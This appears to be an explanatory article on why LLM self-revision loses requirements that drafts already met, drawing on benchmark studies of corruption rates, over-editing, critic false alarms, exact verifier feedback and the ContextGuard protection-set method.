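CL-Bench uses all-or-nothing scoring, so an answer that meets 76% of its requirements gets the same score as an answer that meets none. Suppose a draft meets all m of a task's requirements and each has the same chance γ of being lost, independently of the others. The chance that the task is still solved after a revision is

(1 − γ)^m

With γ at 9.3%, a solved task with five requirements has a 61% chance of remaining solved after revision. The chance falls to 38% with ten requirements and 5% with thirty. CL-Bench tasks average 16.6 requirements, which gives a chance of about 20%.

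The same multiplication works against repairs. If a draft meets all but u of its requirements, the revision has to repair those u and keep the rest, which has the probability

c^u × (1 − γ)^(m − u)

For a draft that misses one requirement out of 17, the chance that a revision meets all 17 is 0.343 × 0.907^16, or 7%. The model repairs the fault about a third of the time, but usually breaks something else. Halving γ would more than double the chance, to 16%.

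Jin and colleagues' results were much better than these formulas predict. Of the 183 tasks that the drafts solved, 123 (67%) were still solved at the end, compared with the predicted 20%. Of the 243 drafts that missed one requirement, 68 (28%) became full solutions. The requirements were not independent in the drafts either. If each had an independent 74.4% chance of being met, the drafts would have solved about 14 of the 1,899 tasks, not 183.

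One reason is that losses cluster in a few tasks, which leaves more of the others intact. A single edit can break several requirements at once. For example, if the library's notice lost its list of open branches, it would lose both the information and the required bullet points. The figures for the 60 broken tasks fit this pattern. If requirements were lost independently at a rate of 2.4%, 67% of solved tasks would keep all their requirements, but then about 49 of the 60 broken tasks should have lost exactly one. Only 26 did, and the other 34 lost two or more.

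Clustering can't be the whole explanation, because the solved tasks also lost fewer requirements in total. Jin and colleagues group the broken tasks by the number of requirements lost, and the groups add up to between 102 and 148 losses. Those losses would be 9.3% of all requirements in the 183 solved tasks only if the tasks averaged six to nine requirements each. The solved tasks must therefore have had far fewer requirements than average, or requirements that were harder to break. Both seem likely, since a model is more likely to solve a task with fewer or easier requirements.

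All-or-nothing scoring counts whole tasks, so the break-even condition needs rates for whole tasks. ContextGuard newly solved 140 of the 1,716 tasks that the drafts had failed, so c is 8.2%, and it broke 60 of the 183 they had solved, so γ is 32.8%. The break-even score is then about 20%. Qwen3.5-4B's drafts solved 9.6% of the tasks, well below that score, so revision produced a net gain. In CL-Bench's original evaluation, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7%, and a revision with the same two rates would have lowered that score by about 1.5 points. A model as strong as GPT-5.1 would probably have better rates than Qwen3.5-4B, but it would need them just to break even.

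## Rewriting more than the fault requires

The library notice no longer met its word limit because the model added an unrequested apology along with the date. Rewriting can break a requirement when the model writes a new answer only loosely based on the draft, or when it keeps most of the draft but changes parts that were already fine. Sometimes the words that need changing also meet another requirement.

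### Answering the task afresh

If the draft has little influence on the revision, the model is in effect attempting the task again, and it may miss requirements that the draft met only by luck.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and people revise. Each first answered a question, then saw it again with an earlier answer, which they could keep or change. They received no feedback or other new information. The main experiment used five models and a group of crowdworkers. One task had 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, which required picking the reasoning behind a given answer. Another required guessing the rating, from 1 to 10, that went with each of 908 film reviews.

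On the mathematics, revision changed the models' accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.5 points, while people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. On the film ratings, the models' mean squared error rose by between 5.1% and 29.2%, while people's fell by 17.8%. The largest increase, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised the typical error only from about 1.26 points to 1.43 on the ten-point scale. People also had more room to improve, since their first ratings were less accurate than any model's. That can't fully explain the difference, because the top three human raters started about level with the best model and still cut their error by 24.8%.

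So revision didn't help the models much, but was it really a fresh attempt? To find out, Tao and colleagues also had each model answer the questions again without seeing its earlier answer. They ran both versions ten times:

| Model | Film error, fresh answer | Film error, revision | Maths accuracy, fresh answer | Maths accuracy, revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.747 | 1.884 | 73.8% | 74.2% |
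| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.967 | 2.240 | 76.7% | 76.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.592 | 2.048 | 82.9% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 1.742 | 2.013 | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.814 | 1.958 | 95.7% | 95.4% |

On the mathematics tasks, models did about as well revising an answer as starting again. The difference was statistically significant only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose revisions were worse than its fresh attempts. Tao and colleagues therefore describe revision as "conditioned re-generation", a new attempt influenced by the old answer.

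The film ratings fit that description less well. Fresh answers were about as accurate as the first ones, so seeing the earlier rating must have made the models less accurate. Part of the loss came from the prompt, which presented the earlier rating as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. When Tao and colleagues used a neutral prompt that asked for a change only if the model found a specific error, the models revised far less often and lost less accuracy, though they still lost some.

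The rest of the loss may occur because revision moves an answer towards the model's usual one. Models almost always made each other's film ratings worse, but they mostly improved people's ratings, which started out less accurate. Tao and colleagues also turned the written explanations from the mathematics task into embeddings, lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings. The models' revised explanations were closer to the average of their fresh explanations than their first ones were. A plain second attempt should be no closer to that average than the first, so revision seems to make an answer more typical of the model. People's revisions moved slightly the other way.

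A pull like this would make it harder to keep requirements that go against a model's habits. If a model usually announces closures with the word "unfortunately", a draft that avoids the word is unusual for that model, and a revision could easily add it.

Four of the five models date from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025. Two newer ones, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, lost 0.4 and 1.1 points on the mathematics when they revised, but Tao and colleagues don't compare those revisions with fresh attempts. The bigger limitation is that each question had a single answer. A model can only keep or change a rating, but it can copy four sentences of a notice and rewrite the fifth, so the experiment doesn't measure how often revising a longer text loses requirements. The loss is avoidable even for single answers, since the models kept their mathematics answer at least 97% of the time when the prompt said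 it was correct.

The correction rate c is the share of unmet requirements that a revision repairs, and the corruption rate γ is the share of met ones that it breaks. Their sum is a first hint of whether the revision is a fresh attempt. If it is, and the model has the same chance q of meeting every requirement, then c is q and γ is 1 − q, so they add up to 100%. If the model copies the draft exactly, both are zero. ContextGuard's rates add up to 43.6%, which suggests a good deal of copying.

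But differences in difficulty between requirements also lower the sum of the break and repair rates. Suppose there are 200 requirements, of which the model always meets 100 and meets the other 100 half the time. The draft meets 150. A fresh answer breaks 25 of those 150 (17%) and repairs 25 of the remaining 50 (50%), so the rates add up to only 67% even though the model copied nothing from the draft. These differences are probably large. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave models five attempts at the same prompt. The extra attempts helped only about two fifths as much as independent attempts would have, because the models kept repeating the same failures.

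A proper test therefore needs to compare revisions with fresh answers to the same tasks. If a revision is no more likely than a fresh answer to meet the requirements that the draft met, the draft isn't helping to preserve them.

### Changing parts that already worked

A model can also over-edit, copying most of a draft faithfully but still changing more than it needs to. Over-editing is easiest to measure in code, where researchers can plant a fault and know exactly what the smallest repair is.

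In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small faults in each of 400 short Python programs, for example by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to". The minimal fix for each program is to undo the planted changes. Half of these fixes change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a program needs a correction to one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding code to check the inputs, convert data types, handle missing values and resample a curve. Its version and the one-line fix pass the same five tests. The researchers gave this program to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose repairs always passed, the median number of inserted lines per model ranged from 2 to 60, so the task didn't require a large rewrite.

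They measured edits by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one program into another. They divided it by the length of the longer program and subtracted the distance for the minimal fix:

excess = d(model's repair, faulty program) − d(minimal fix, faulty program)

An excess of zero means the model changed no more than the minimal fix did. The average was 0.195, or about 20 unnecessary token changes in a 100-token function.

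Zhu and colleagues then added the clause "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request. The average excess fell to 0.131, and the share of programs that passed their tests rose by 2.3 points to 83.7%. The excess fell in all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and the pass rate rose in 40. A single general clause made this much difference, so over-editing is partly a default that developers can change.

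The higher pass rate suggests that some of the unneeded edits had been breaking programs, but the clause may have raised it in another way. For instance, the clause implies that most of the code is right, which could help a model look for a small fault instead of a large one.

A repair can over-edit a program without causing a regression. The excess figures cover only repairs that passed, so the tests detected no losses in those programs. Some large edits are also legitimate. A reviewer examined 100 passing repairs with a high excess and judged that 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were valid alternative fixes, and four were unclear.

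But tests check only some of what a program should do. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the changes in all 8,195 passing repairs from five models. One label, "contract drift", covers changes to a program's outputs or side effects, including changes to data it was given. GPT-5.5 applied it to 1.6% of repairs with no excess, 17.9% of those with an excess of up to 0.1, and more than a third of the 530 largest rewrites. These figures are rough because five models that labelled the same sample agreed only moderately on this category, and larger edits contain more changes to flag. Some of the changes may be harmless, but others could break requirements that no test covers.

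*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) gives more direct evidence of damage. It planted up to four one-line faults in each program and told models to make minimal edits. GPT-5.1-Codex's repairs passed the tests 76.1% of the time, but its precision, roughly the share of its edits that a correct fix needed, was 39.7%. The paper also examined a sample of failed repairs that contained some correct edits. In 39.2% of them, the model had fixed every planted fault but introduced new errors that made the tests fail.

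The library notice's problem also occurs in code, though this figure is a share of failures, not of all repairs. Models that edit more don't necessarily break more. On a second set of programs, with faults several lines long, GPT-5.5 had lower precision than Claude Opus 4.7 (60.9% against 77.8%) but passed the tests more often (84.3% against 75.8%). Each unneeded edit could break something, but how often that happens depends on how well the model edits.

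Models over-edit prose too. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) compares how people and models edit arguments to make them more appropriate for a discussion. Models often made several scattered edits and tended to change the meaning noticeably, while people made self-contained edits that preserved it.

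Undoing the unneeded edits and checking again can show whether over-editing caused a particular loss. Deleting the apology from the library's rewrite would bring it back under 100 words and leave the date in place, so the apology caused the loss. The same test would help with the infrastructure code, where most regressions came with restructuring. If restoring the unrelated blocks makes a failed security check pass again, and the repair still works, the restructuring caused the failure.

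### When the same words serve several requirements

Sometimes undoing the damage also undoes the repair. Suppose the library's draft had been 99 words instead of 94. Adding "on 9 March" brings it to 102 words, which is over the limit. Removing those words brings the draft back within the limit but loses the date. The two requirements are coupled because both depend on the same words. They don't conflict, since the model could meet both by adding the date and cutting two words elsewhere, but it has to make both changes in the same revision.

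Eshghie gives a real example of the loops that coupling can cause. GPT-4.1-nano had to summarise a paragraph in a tweet of under 100 characters that included three keywords. Its first attempt was too long. The second was short enough but left out a keyword, and the third had all three keywords but was too long again. The model then received an instruction that named both requirements, and its next tweet met both.

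The final tweet shows that the requirements were compatible. The joint instruction may not have made the difference, since this is one example and another ordinary retry might have worked. Still, feedback on one fault at a time plausibly leads to this kind of loop, because a model told only that its tweet is too long can cut any words, including the keywords.

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, separate hard conflicts from soft ones. In a hard conflict, no answer can follow both instructions, as when one requires the word "confidential" and the other forbids it. In a soft conflict, following both is difficult but possible. Their example is an answer of at least 300 words that never repeats a word.

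One answer that meets two requirements is enough to show that they don't conflict outright. Repeated failure doesn't prove that they do, because the model may not be good enough. Proving a hard conflict takes an argument, and checking requirements in pairs can miss a conflict among three or more. Suppose a text must have at least 100 words, at most five sentences, and at most 15 words in each sentence. Any two of these requirements are easy to meet together, but meeting all three is impossible because five sentences of 15 words make only 75 words.

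Further rounds of revision can't resolve a hard conflict, so the model has to break a requirement. Vasileva wrote 444 prompts that were provably impossible to satisfy, including one that banned the letter "e" and required the word "telephone". In such conflicts, models tended to include the required word and break the ban. *ConInstruct* (2025) reports that adding a conflicting constraint makes models less likely to meet the original ones, and that models are more likely to follow constraints that come later in an instruction. The criticism in a revision prompt usually comes after the request, so it may have the same advantage over the original requirements, but this is a guess because the finding concerns a single set of instructions.

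Some requirements conflict only when read a certain way. For example, "be concise" and "provide detailed explanations" conflict only if being concise means leaving out details. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes an extra instruction to reconcile such a pair, such as asking for precise language that still includes the necessary details. An extra instruction could not resolve the conflict between the banned letter and the telephone.

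### How common coupling is

Elder and colleagues tried to measure the tension among the instructions in a list. They gave models each pair of instructions on its own and counted how often the models failed to follow at least one. For each list, they added up these counts over all pairs and divided by the number of instructions. The average score rose from 0.24 for lists of two to 2.03 for lists of ten. They think this tension partly explains why models follow a smaller share of the instructions in longer lists.

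The score rises almost entirely because each instruction has more partners in a longer list. It has one in a list of two and nine in a list of ten. Dividing the scores by the number of partners gives 0.24 and 0.23, so the average pair was no harder in the longer lists. More pairs create more chances for conflict, but the score doesn't measure how much conflict there is, because it also counts failures with other causes. If a model can follow one instruction only half the time, it will fail at least half the time when that instruction is paired with any other. Isolating the conflict would also require testing each instruction alone.

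*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts with up to 20 constraints. Nearly all the models were more likely to miss a readability target when they used the required keywords. The correlation was −0.28 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.32 for Mixtral, where −1 is a perfect trade-off and 0 is no relationship. This is plausible because product vocabulary can make sentences harder to read.

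Vasileva, by contrast, found few signs of trade-offs in 15 models given up to 12 constraints at once. Across 601 pairs, the average correlation between failures was +0.07. The strongest correlations were positive and arose when constraints depended on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails the sentence count and probably also fails to spell a given word with the first letters of its sentences. Such shared failures could help explain why ContextGuard's losses clustered in a few tasks.

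The near-independence is partly a result of how Vasileva built the test. A program removed incompatible combinations of constraints in advance, rejecting about 98% of combinations with 12 constraints. Both sets of correlations also come from first drafts. A model writing from scratch can balance length against keywords as it goes, but a revision aimed only at length may upset that balance. Low correlations in first drafts therefore don't rule out dependence between constraints in revisions.

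To show that repairing one requirement can break another during self-revision, researchers would need records of what each revision repaired and broke. Suppose a model tries to add missing dates. If it breaks the word limit more often when it succeeds than when it fails, the two requirements are probably coupled. Researchers could then ask for both in the same instruction and give a control group an ordinary retry. If the joint instruction prevents more losses than the retry, repairing one fault at a time was part of the problem.

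## Wrong criticism, and what still fails when criticism is perfect

A revision usually starts from criticism, and wrong criticism can make a model break a requirement it would otherwise have left alone. Suppose the model criticising the library's notice objects that the bulleted list of open branches looks too official and recommends a sentence instead. The rewrite follows this advice and loses the required bullet points. It changes only what the criticism mentioned, so the mistake lies in the criticism, which was a false alarm because it reported a fault in something that was right.

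### How false alarms become regressions

The criticism in a self-refinement loop is usually a list of faults. If the word limit isn't on the list, the model revising the draft can't tell whether the critic checked the limit or overlooked it. Many critics also have instructions to find something to criticize. The stricter critic in *ATLAS*, for example, can't approve a first draft. When a draft has no faults, a critic that follows such instructions can offer only false alarms or matters of taste.

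Criticism also becomes less reliable as drafts improve, even if the critic's error rates stay the same. Suppose a critic notices 80% of unmet requirements and wrongly reports 5% of met ones as unmet. If a draft meets 75 of 100 requirements, the critic reports 20 real faults and about four false ones. If the draft meets 95, it reports four real faults and about five false ones, so more than half of its criticisms are wrong.

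The corruption rate γ can be split according to whether the critic raised a false alarm:

γ = f × b₁ + (1 − f) × b₀

Here f is the share of met requirements that the critic wrongly reports as unmet. The revision breaks a share b₁ of those, and a share b₀ of the met requirements that the critic did not flag. If f is 10%, b₁ is 50% and b₀ is 3%, then γ, the overall share of met requirements that the revision breaks, is 7.7%. A perfect critic would reduce f to zero, but γ would still be 3%, because the model can over-edit or break one requirement while repairing another.

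*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* divides self-correction into detecting, locating and correcting an error. All three abilities affect how many faults a revision repairs. A model could be good at all of them and still have a high b₀, so how well it keeps the rest of the answer intact should be measured separately.

*CRITICTOOL* (2025), a test of how models handle errors in calls to outside tools, found that poorly performing models tended to mistake correct steps for errors. Models also missed real errors, especially when they had chosen the wrong tool but given it valid inputs, because this produced no error message.

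A low corruption rate doesn't prove that a model can recognise a right answer. Reitich had Qwen 2.5 choose among four answers that Llama 3.2 had written to each of 200 school mathematics problems. One of the four served as the original answer, and the prompt listed it first. When the original was right, Qwen kept it 93% of the time. After Reitich shuffled the order, Qwen kept it only 28% of the time, so it had largely been favouring whichever answer came first. The corruption rate rose only from 1.7% to 8.4%, because the other answers were often right too.

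### GPT-4's lost answers

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that self-criticism can do harm. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again with the review in its prompt. As mentioned earlier, GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of this, and it fell to 178 after a second. It reached 195 when it revised only the answers the researchers knew to be wrong.

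Reitich's bounds of 8 and 17 broken answers in the first round put γ between 4.2% and 8.9%. The score of 195 gives a rough idea of where γ lies in that range. GPT-4 repaired four of its nine wrong answers when it revised only those. If it also repaired four when it revised everything, it must have broken 12 right answers to finish with 183. This is only an illustration, because the version with known answers allowed up to two rounds.

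GPT-3.5 did much worse on multiple-choice common-sense questions, where one round of review cut its accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. It must have changed nearly half of its right answers to wrong ones, and more if it also corrected some wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often looked relevant, and that being asked to review its answer may have pushed the model towards one of them.

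They also tried three review prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2. The accuracies after one round were:

| Review prompt, in essence | GPT-4-Turbo, maths | GPT-4-Turbo, common sense | Llama 2, maths | Llama 2, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 91.5% | 84.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| The answer may be right or wrong; report serious problems | 88.0% | 81.5% | 43.5% | 37.5% |
| Decide whether it is right; if not, find the problems | 90.0% | 74.5% | 46.5% | 26.0% |
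| Verify whether it is right, and explain | 91.0% | 81.5% | 58.0% | 24.0% |

The prompt that didn't mention problems with the answer did the least damage on mathematics, which would fit the idea that asking for faults produces false alarms. But the same prompt did the most damage to Llama 2's common-sense answers. GPT-4-Turbo's mathematics results also differed between prompts by only a few answers out of 200. The wording matters, but these results don't show which wording is safest.

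Huang and colleagues also tested self-refinement on a task with explicit requirements, in which a model had to use a list of given concepts in its writing. Madaan and colleagues had reported large gains on this task. With the same prompts, Huang and colleagues also found a gain, from 53.0 to 61.1, but the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When they put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8, and self-refinement lowered that to 75.1. Some of the original gain therefore came from instructions that should have been in the first prompt. The better first drafts also left revision with fewer missing concepts to add and more existing ones it could drop.

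These models are all old. The 195 is probably the result that has held up best, because it shows how much a revision step can gain from leaving correct answers alone. But leaving correct answers alone protects only answers that are entirely correct. The library's first draft lacked its date, so a checker would have correctly sent it for revision, and the revision could still have broken the word limit.

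### Helpful text that breaks working programs

Text in the revision prompt can cause regressions without criticising anything. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own working programs, Reitich found that helper text from Mistral raised the number it broke from 28 to 100. Each program went through both versions of the revision:

| | Programs |
|---|---|
| Broken with or without the helper text | 17 |
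| Broken only without it | 11 |
| Broken only with it | 83 |
| Working after both revisions | 246 |

The instruction, settings and tests were the same in both cases, so the added text must account for the difference. All the programs passed their tests beforehand, so there were no test failures for the added text to help fix. It might have been useful for failing programs, which this experiment left out.

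Even without the helper text, Llama broke 28 of the working programs (7.8%) when it revised them, though nobody had criticised them. Both models are small, and a stronger one would probably break fewer. But a developer who adds search results, a second opinion or another model's solution to a revision prompt should measure how this affects drafts that are already right.

### When the model learns which requirements it missed

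In RefineBench, Lee and colleagues found that models gained almost nothing when they had to find their own faults, but most of the larger ones improved greatly when told which checklist items they had failed. The main score is all-or-nothing, so it can miss partial losses. Lee and colleagues count gains and losses separately only for DeepSeek's reasoning models. For the other models, they give the average share of items met, which is enough to show that many of them lost items while refining their own answers:

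| Model | Whole checklist met, first answer | After four revisions | Items met, first answer | After four revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 72.5% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.9% | 25.5% | 67.8% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 67.9% | 64.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4% | 16.2% | 60.7% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 44.8% | 34.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.5% | 4.7% | 47.3% | 37.5% |

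Claude Sonnet 4 completed slightly more checklists after revising but met fewer items overall. Its item score fell 3.9 points from 60.7, so it lost at least 6% of the items it had met, and more if it also repaired some. GPT-4.1 judged the items and agreed with human experts 90% of the time. Random judging errors would add both false losses and false repairs, so they are unlikely to explain a large net fall.

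DeepSeek-R1's losses varied widely between revisions. In the first revision, it broke about 6% of the items it had met and repaired 3% of the others. In the second, it broke 43% and repaired 14%. Its share of completed checklists rose from 8.5% to 8.6% over the second revision, so the main score alone would not have revealed the losses. The jump in γ also shows that the first round can't reliably predict later ones.

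Lee and colleagues also gave two models the whole checklist during revision, without marking which items they had failed. By its last answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 31.3% of the checklists without the list, 75.8% with it, and 94.7% when the feedback named the failed items. The figures for Llama 3.1 70B were 4.6%, 48.2% and 69.7%. Seeing the list gave both models about two thirds of the improvement they made when the failed items were named. Much of the models' difficulty in finding their own faults therefore came from not knowing what the graders wanted. A user who states every requirement in the prompt has already given the model the list, so the near-zero gains without it probably exaggerate how hard it is for models to find stated requirements they have missed.

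However, even accurate feedback didn't stop models from losing items that the feedback hadn't mentioned. After one round of feedback listing exactly which items it had failed, Llama 3.1 405B met 82.8% of all checklist items. After the next round it met 78.3%, even though the share of checklists it completed rose from 45.0% to 54.9%. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, with a smaller drop in items met.

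The newer *CCTU* describes similar losses in tool use. A program checked each step and sent the model a detailed account of any violation. In their thinking modes, where models reason at length before acting, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 sometimes changed already correct inputs while fixing others, so the errors persisted. The paper gives examples but doesn't report how often this happened.

### When a program reports every remaining fault

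Jiang and colleagues designed their 2026 study to remove bad criticism altogether. A program checked each draft by fixed rules and reported every remaining violation, and the same rules decided whether the model had succeeded. They tested 19 models on 480 tasks of each of three types:

- Exact length: the text must have an exact number of words, between 10 and 500, and contain three to five given words or phrases, which the paper calls anchors.
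- Lexical: given words must appear, in some tasks at a set position or at the end of a set sentence. Some tasks also fix the number of words or sentences.
- Compositional: the text must have a set number of sentences and either avoid certain words or keep each sentence within a length range.

On an exact-length task, for example, the report listed the current and required word counts, the number of words to add or remove, and any missing anchors. The model could revise up to eight times, and the run ended as soon as a draft met every constraint. The table shows, for eight of the models, the share of tasks solved by the first draft and by the end of the run.

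| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Final mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% → 99.6% | 71.9% → 99.8% | 96.5% → 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% → 99.0% | 52.9% → 98.8% | 98.5% → 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% → 96.2% | 51.3% → 82.3% | 96.9% → 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% → 79.4% | 33.3% → 50.8% | 71.3% → 97.3% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8% → 70.1% | 44.8% → 54.8% | 77.1% → 97.1% | 74.0% |
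| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3% → 88.1% | 16.0% → 42.9% | 56.9% → 86.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% → 15.6% | 28.3% → 43.3% | 40.6% → 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% → 1.5% | 22.7% → 24.2% | 26.0% → 26.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 solved almost every task when given exact feedback and eight attempts. A developer who uses a model this capable and can check every requirement with a program has little reason to worry about the final result on similar tasks. Most other models still fell well short with the same feedback, and the smallest barely improved.

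Even the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually needed several attempts to reach an exact length, although it was told exactly how many words to add or remove. Its first revision solved only 29% of the exact-length tasks that its first draft had failed. The next three revisions solved 45%, 58% and 75% of the tasks still unsolved at each round. The rate rose, although one would expect it to fall if only the hardest faults remained. A likely reason is that each revision brought the text closer to the right length and left a smaller change to make.

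### Knowing the fault but failing to fix it

Better starting drafts can't explain why Llama 3.1 8B finishes more tasks than Qwen3 14B, Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B. Size can't either, since Llama is the smallest of the four. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of drafts by giving different models the same ones for 240 exact-length tasks. Starting from Llama's drafts, Llama completed 76% of the tasks, while the other three completed between 13% and 34%. Starting from the other models' drafts, Llama completed between 81% and 85%, while the models that had written them completed between 8% and 25%.

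A simpler test, in which each model had to lengthen or shorten a fixed text by 1 to 50 words, shows what went wrong. Llama 3.1 8B moved the length in the right direction 90% of the time, but in 21% of cases the text ended up further from the target, for instance because the model cut far too much. Qwen3 8B moved the length in the right direction only 47% of the time, and in half of cases the word count didn't change at all.

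Jiang and colleagues also studied the version of Llama 3.1 8B that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether the text was too long or too short from the model's internal activity just before it wrote a revision. The classifier was right 90% of the time. On similar examples, the model edited in the right direction only 25% of the time. The classifier's accuracy isn't surprising, because the feedback had stated the direction, but the model evidently made little use of that information.

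### Repeated drafts and deleted conversations

Most failed runs stopped making progress. The model returned an exact copy of an earlier draft in 85% of failed exact-length runs, 79% of failed lexical runs and 90% of failed compositional runs. These figures include the runs that ended with the same text three times in a row.

Repetition predicted later failure. Among 6,274 exact-length runs that remained unsolved after four revisions, Jiang and colleagues compared runs made up entirely of repeats with runs that had none. After adjusting for the current length error, the missing anchors and other differences, they found that the odds of a later success were about 5% as high for the runs made up of repeats. That doesn't prove that repetition causes failure, since a model may repeat itself because it can't make the required change. When the researchers extended 144 failed runs to as many as 32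 revisions, only 12 succeeded, and ten of those were by Llama 3.1 8B.

One possible cause is that the model copies the earlier drafts in its prompt. The researchers tested this by taking runs that had begun to repeat and continuing each in two ways. One continuation kept the whole conversation, and the other kept only the task, the current draft and the current feedback.

| Exact-length runs | Increase in share writing a new draft next | Solved with full conversation | Solved after deletion |
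|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (83 runs) | 42 points | 9 (11%) | 18 (22%) |
| GLM-4 9B (120 runs) | 49 points | 4 (3%) | 10 (8%) |

Deleting the conversation made both models much more likely to try something new, but most runs still failed. Results were less consistent for three other models on lexical and compositional tasks, where deletion changed the share of runs that produced a new draft by between −61 and +36 points, depending on the model and task. The final success rate changed by between −1 and +6 points, except in one group with only 11 runs.

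Some of the negative results come from the design of the test. If the first revision copies the draft, deleting the conversation recreates the prompt that produced the copy. These models always chose the most likely next token, so they copied the draft again in 199 of 209 such cases. Without those cases, Qwen3 14B's result on sentence length changed from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 13. Deleting old drafts is therefore worth trying when a model is stuck after several revisions, but it can't be relied on to finish the task.

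### Requirements lost despite exact feedback

A model can solve nearly every task in this study and still lose requirements along the way. If it drops an anchor in one revision and restores it in the next, the run can still count as a success.

The anchors could give a direct count of regressions, since an anchor that appears in one draft but not the next is a lost requirement. Jiang and colleagues checked the anchors after every revision but don't report how often a revision lost one. They define an "anchor failure" as a run that ends at the right length with an anchor missing, but their text gives no number for these. Even that number wouldn't show how often revisions lost anchors, because a missing anchor may never have been in any draft.

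Five runs, by models accessed through an API, reached the exact word count and later lost it. A run continues only while a requirement is unmet, so those drafts must have lacked an anchor. The feedback reported only real faults, but a later revision still broke the word count. The library lost its word limit in much the same way. Five is few compared with the 3,359 runs in that part of the study, but that doesn't mean γ was low. Few drafts can have had both the exact word count and a missing anchor, so few were at risk of this loss.

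Getting stuck seems to have been more common than drifting away from the required length. Of the 650 exact-length runs that failed on the API models, 90% ended as close to the target length as they had ever been. That figure measures only length, so a model could have kept the length steady while losing anchors or other content.

There is some evidence that content did go missing. In a check after the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues counted an exact-length run as successful only if it also kept all the relevant named entities, such as people and places. This lowered Llama 3.1 70B's success rate slightly, from about 88% to 85%, but lowered Qwen3.7 Plus's from 43% to 31%. More than a quarter of Qwen's original successes had passed the program's checks without keeping all the names. The feedback couldn't include missing names because the program checked only the anchors and the word count.

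Even for the anchors, the feedback listed only those that were missing. The model had to compare the draft with the original task to see which ones to keep. Researchers could measure how much this matters by adding the requirements already met to the feedback in half of the runs and comparing how many anchors are lost in each half.

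## How a protection set works, step by step

In ContextGuard, which Jin and colleagues published in May 2026, the model checks its own draft, then revises it using a protection set, which lists what to keep, and a fix set, which lists suspected faults. The feedback in the study by Jiang and colleagues did not list what to keep.

Earlier methods used similar ideas. Park (2025), in *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, reports that regenerating a whole answer often dropped parts that had been right, so Park's method has the model change only the parts that the feedback criticises. Park also describes ReSearch, a 2024 method that splits an answer into separate claims, judges each one, and puts those judged correct into the prompt for the next attempt. ContextGuard extends this approach from facts to requirements such as format and tone.

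### From draft to final answer

ContextGuard involves no training. It takes one model through a fixed series of steps:

1. The software adds a reminder to the end of the task. The reminder tells the model to re-read and follow all its instructions, then repeats the final request.
2. The model writes a draft.
3. The model compares the draft with the task and sorts its findings into four lists: confirmed constraints (A), confirmed facts (B), possibly missed requirements (C) and possibly wrong content (D).
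4. A further check, which depends on the type of task, lists requirements that the draft satisfies (O) and faults that it contains (E).
5. The software combines the lists into a fix set and a protection set.
6. If the fix set is empty, the draft becomes the final answer.
7. Otherwise, the model revises the draft once.
8. A revision guard compares the revision with the draft. If the revision looks destructive, the draft becomes the final answer.

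The reminder is there because CL-Bench tasks average about 10,400 tokens, and standing instructions near the start can lose prominence beside the final request.

In symbols, the fix set F and the protection set P are

F = C ∪ D ∪ E

P = A ∪ B ∪ O

The symbol ∪ means union, so F contains every entry in C, D or E, and P contains every entry in A, B or O. For the library's original draft, the lists might look like this:

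| List | What it holds | Possible entry for the library notice | Goes into |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Constraints and reasoning judged correct | Sounds like a friendly librarian | Protection set |
| B | Facts from the task used correctly | Names the right open branches | Protection set |
| C | Requirements possibly missed | Doesn't say when the library will be shut | Fix set |
| D | Content possibly wrong | (none) | Fix set |
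| O | Requirements that passed the further check | Lists the branches as bullet points | Protection set |
| E | Faults found by the further check | Required words "9 March" are missing | Fix set |

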